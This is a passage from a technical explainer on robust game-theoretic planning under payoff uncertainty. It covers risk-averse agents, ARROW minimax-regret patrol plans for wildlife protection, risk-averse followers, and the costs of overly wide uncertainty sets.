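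The results in Overcooked favour caution more clearly. With a partner that took the fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their original score. Agents trained with Nash equilibrium, risk-neutral quantal response or only slight risk aversion kept less than 40%. When agents trained by different methods were paired, the risk-averse agent nearly always earned at least as much as its Nash-trained partner. Risk-neutral quantal response did only about as well as Nash in these pairings, so Gonzales and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to risk aversion. The experiments changed the partners rather than the payoffs, so only the theorem directly concerns payoff errors.

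### Leaders who allow for payoff intervals

In a Stackelberg game, a small margin can remove a large risk. In the two-target game, even coverage left the defender exposed to an error of 0.01 in the attacker's payoff. Suppose the defender covers the first target with probability 0.55 and the second with 0.45. If the attacker values the first target at v and the second at 5, it chooses the second whenever

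0.45v < 0.55 × 5, or v < 6.1.

The defender's expected loss there is 0.55 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.05 protects against an error of up to about 1.1 in the value of the first target.

When there are many targets, the analyst gives every payoff an interval and computes the plan with an algorithm. Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, in *Making the most of Our Regrets*, developed ARROW for wildlife patrols, where rangers don't know exactly how many animals live in each area. The poacher's reward depends on animal density, and the game is zero-sum, so both sides' payoffs are uncertain. ARROW minimises the largest regret over all payoffs in the intervals. It assumes that poachers respond noisily, following a variant of quantal response that weights features of each target, such as coverage, reward and distance.

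The program cannot check every combination of payoffs, so it repeats these steps:

1. Choose some payoffs from the intervals and find the best patrol plan for each.
2. Find the plan with the smallest maximum regret over those payoffs.
3. Search the intervals for payoffs that would give this plan an even larger regret.
4. Add those payoffs to the list and return to step 2, until the search finds nothing worse.

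Nguyen and colleagues give an example with one patrol and two targets. The attacker's reward is between 2 and 3 at the first target and between 5 and 7 at the second. The penalty for getting caught is between 0 and 2 at the first and between 9 and 10 at the second. ARROW covers the first target with probability 0.35 and the second with probability 0.65. Its regret is largest when the attacker has a reward of 3 and no penalty at the first target, and a reward of 5 and a penalty of 10 at the second. The defender then gets −0.14. Coverage of 0.48 and 0.52 would have earned 2.06, because more attacks would go to the second target, where catching the attacker is worth 10. The regret is the difference, 2.20, and no other plan has a smaller maximum regret.

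In simulated parks, ARROW's plans had significantly lower maximum regret than maximin plans or plans that assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Nguyen and colleagues also tested ARROW on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, using ten random sets of 50 one-kilometre squares and adding intervals of width 5 or 10 to the animal densities. ARROW's plans had much lower maximum regret than the rangers' actual patrols.

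These comparisons favour ARROW because they use the quantity it minimises. They show that the largest loss a payoff error could cause is smaller under ARROW's plans, but not that those plans would have saved more animals. ARROW also assumes that the model of poachers' behaviour is correct. The version used here predicted attacks better than the alternatives tested on the park's data, but its accuracy was moderate, at 0.73 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

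A second version, ARROW-Perfect, assumes that the attacker always picks the best target, so it doesn't need data on past attacks. It solved games with 800 targets in 53 seconds on average. The drawback is that poachers may not be perfectly rational, and the assumption of perfect rationality predicted the Ugandan attacks very poorly.

### Followers with other risks and incentives

Even a leader with accurate estimates may face payoffs that vary from day to day. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) presents a model in which the leader and the follower can have different attitudes to this risk. Suppose one poaching area yields 1 in dry weather and 0 in wet weather, another does the opposite, and wet and dry weather are equally likely. A risk-averse poacher prefers to split the snares evenly between the two areas and get 0.5 in any weather.

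Such hedging can make the follower's response shift gradually as the leader's plan changes, avoiding the jumps that ties cause. It doesn't help if the tied options pay the same in every kind of weather, because risk aversion then gives the follower no reason to choose between them. Sinha proves that finding even an approximate solution to these games is NP-hard in general. In an experiment with data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more risk-averse simulated attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the best patrols changed as well.

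A leader with several followers also has to consider how they respond to each other. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, train a leader against the worst approximate equilibrium of its followers instead of listing their possible payoffs. If the followers' true payoffs are close to the estimates, their behaviour is still an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game, so the training accounts for it. In a simulated economy, a tax policy trained this way raised welfare by up to 15%, even with taxpayers whose behaviour was not included in training.

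Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard in general, but Zhao and colleagues give an efficient approximation for *smooth* games, in which selfish behaviour can reduce the total payoff by only a limited amount. The approximation may miss the worst response, so it protects less well than an exact worst-case calculation would.

### Uncertainty sets that are too wide

Planning for a wider range of possible payoffs protects against more errors, but it increases the decision-maker's loss when the estimates are right. In the two-target game, allowing for an attacker who values the first target at up to 7.5 requires covering that target at 0.6. Allowing for 20 requires 0.8, and allowing for 50 requires 0.91. The defender's loss from an attack on the second target equals the coverage of the first. If the true value is 5, the plan that allows for 50 therefore loses 0.91, when a loss of 0.5 was possible.

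At a coverage of 0.91, attacks on the two targets cost the defender the same, so widening the range would not change the maximin plan. Minimax regret is slightly less cautious. If any value from 5 upwards is allowed, the minimax-regret plan covers the first target with probability 0.875, which limits the regret to 0.375. Compared with the maximin plan, the defender loses more to attackers with extreme preferences but less to ordinary ones.

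A single far-fetched possibility can also determine the decision. Suppose the firm choosing between A, B and C adds a third set of estimates, under which the options pay −30, −31 and −32. Maximin now picks A because A pays 1 more than B in a case that may have almost no chance of occurring. Minimax regret still picks B, because the regrets under the new set are at most 2. But a far-fetched case with large differences between the options could change that choice too.

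Ensembles that use the lowest score have a similar problem. If the models' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score is on average 1.16 below the true reward with five models and 2.51 below with a hundred. Adding models therefore makes the policy more cautious even without new evidence that the answers are bad. It also penalises good but unusual answers the most if those are the ones the models disagree about.

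Ranges can be too wide in combination even if each is reasonable. Suppose a plan's payoff is the average of 100 estimates with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. Allowing every estimate to be too high by 2 lowers the plan's worst case by 2. But the error in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so an allowance of 0.2 protects the plan about as well as an allowance of 2 protects a single estimate. If the errors have a common cause, such as loss aversion in every standard gamble, they don't cancel, and the larger allowance may be right.

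*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) defines the *opportunity cost of uncertainty* as the extra profit a player could get with less uncertainty. It measures this cost by scaling the uncertainty range between zero and its full width. An analyst can likewise solve the problem at several widths and compare the cost at each with the price of better data.

Nguyen and colleagues apply this to drone surveys of animal density. After each flight, ARROW recalculates the patrol plan and its maximum regret, and the drone then surveys the areas that contribute most to that regret. In simulations on a grid of 25 areas, where each flight halved the intervals for the areas it covered, choosing flights this way reduced regret significantly faster than flying at random. The surveys stop when the regret falls below a level the defender accepts or the flying budget runs out.
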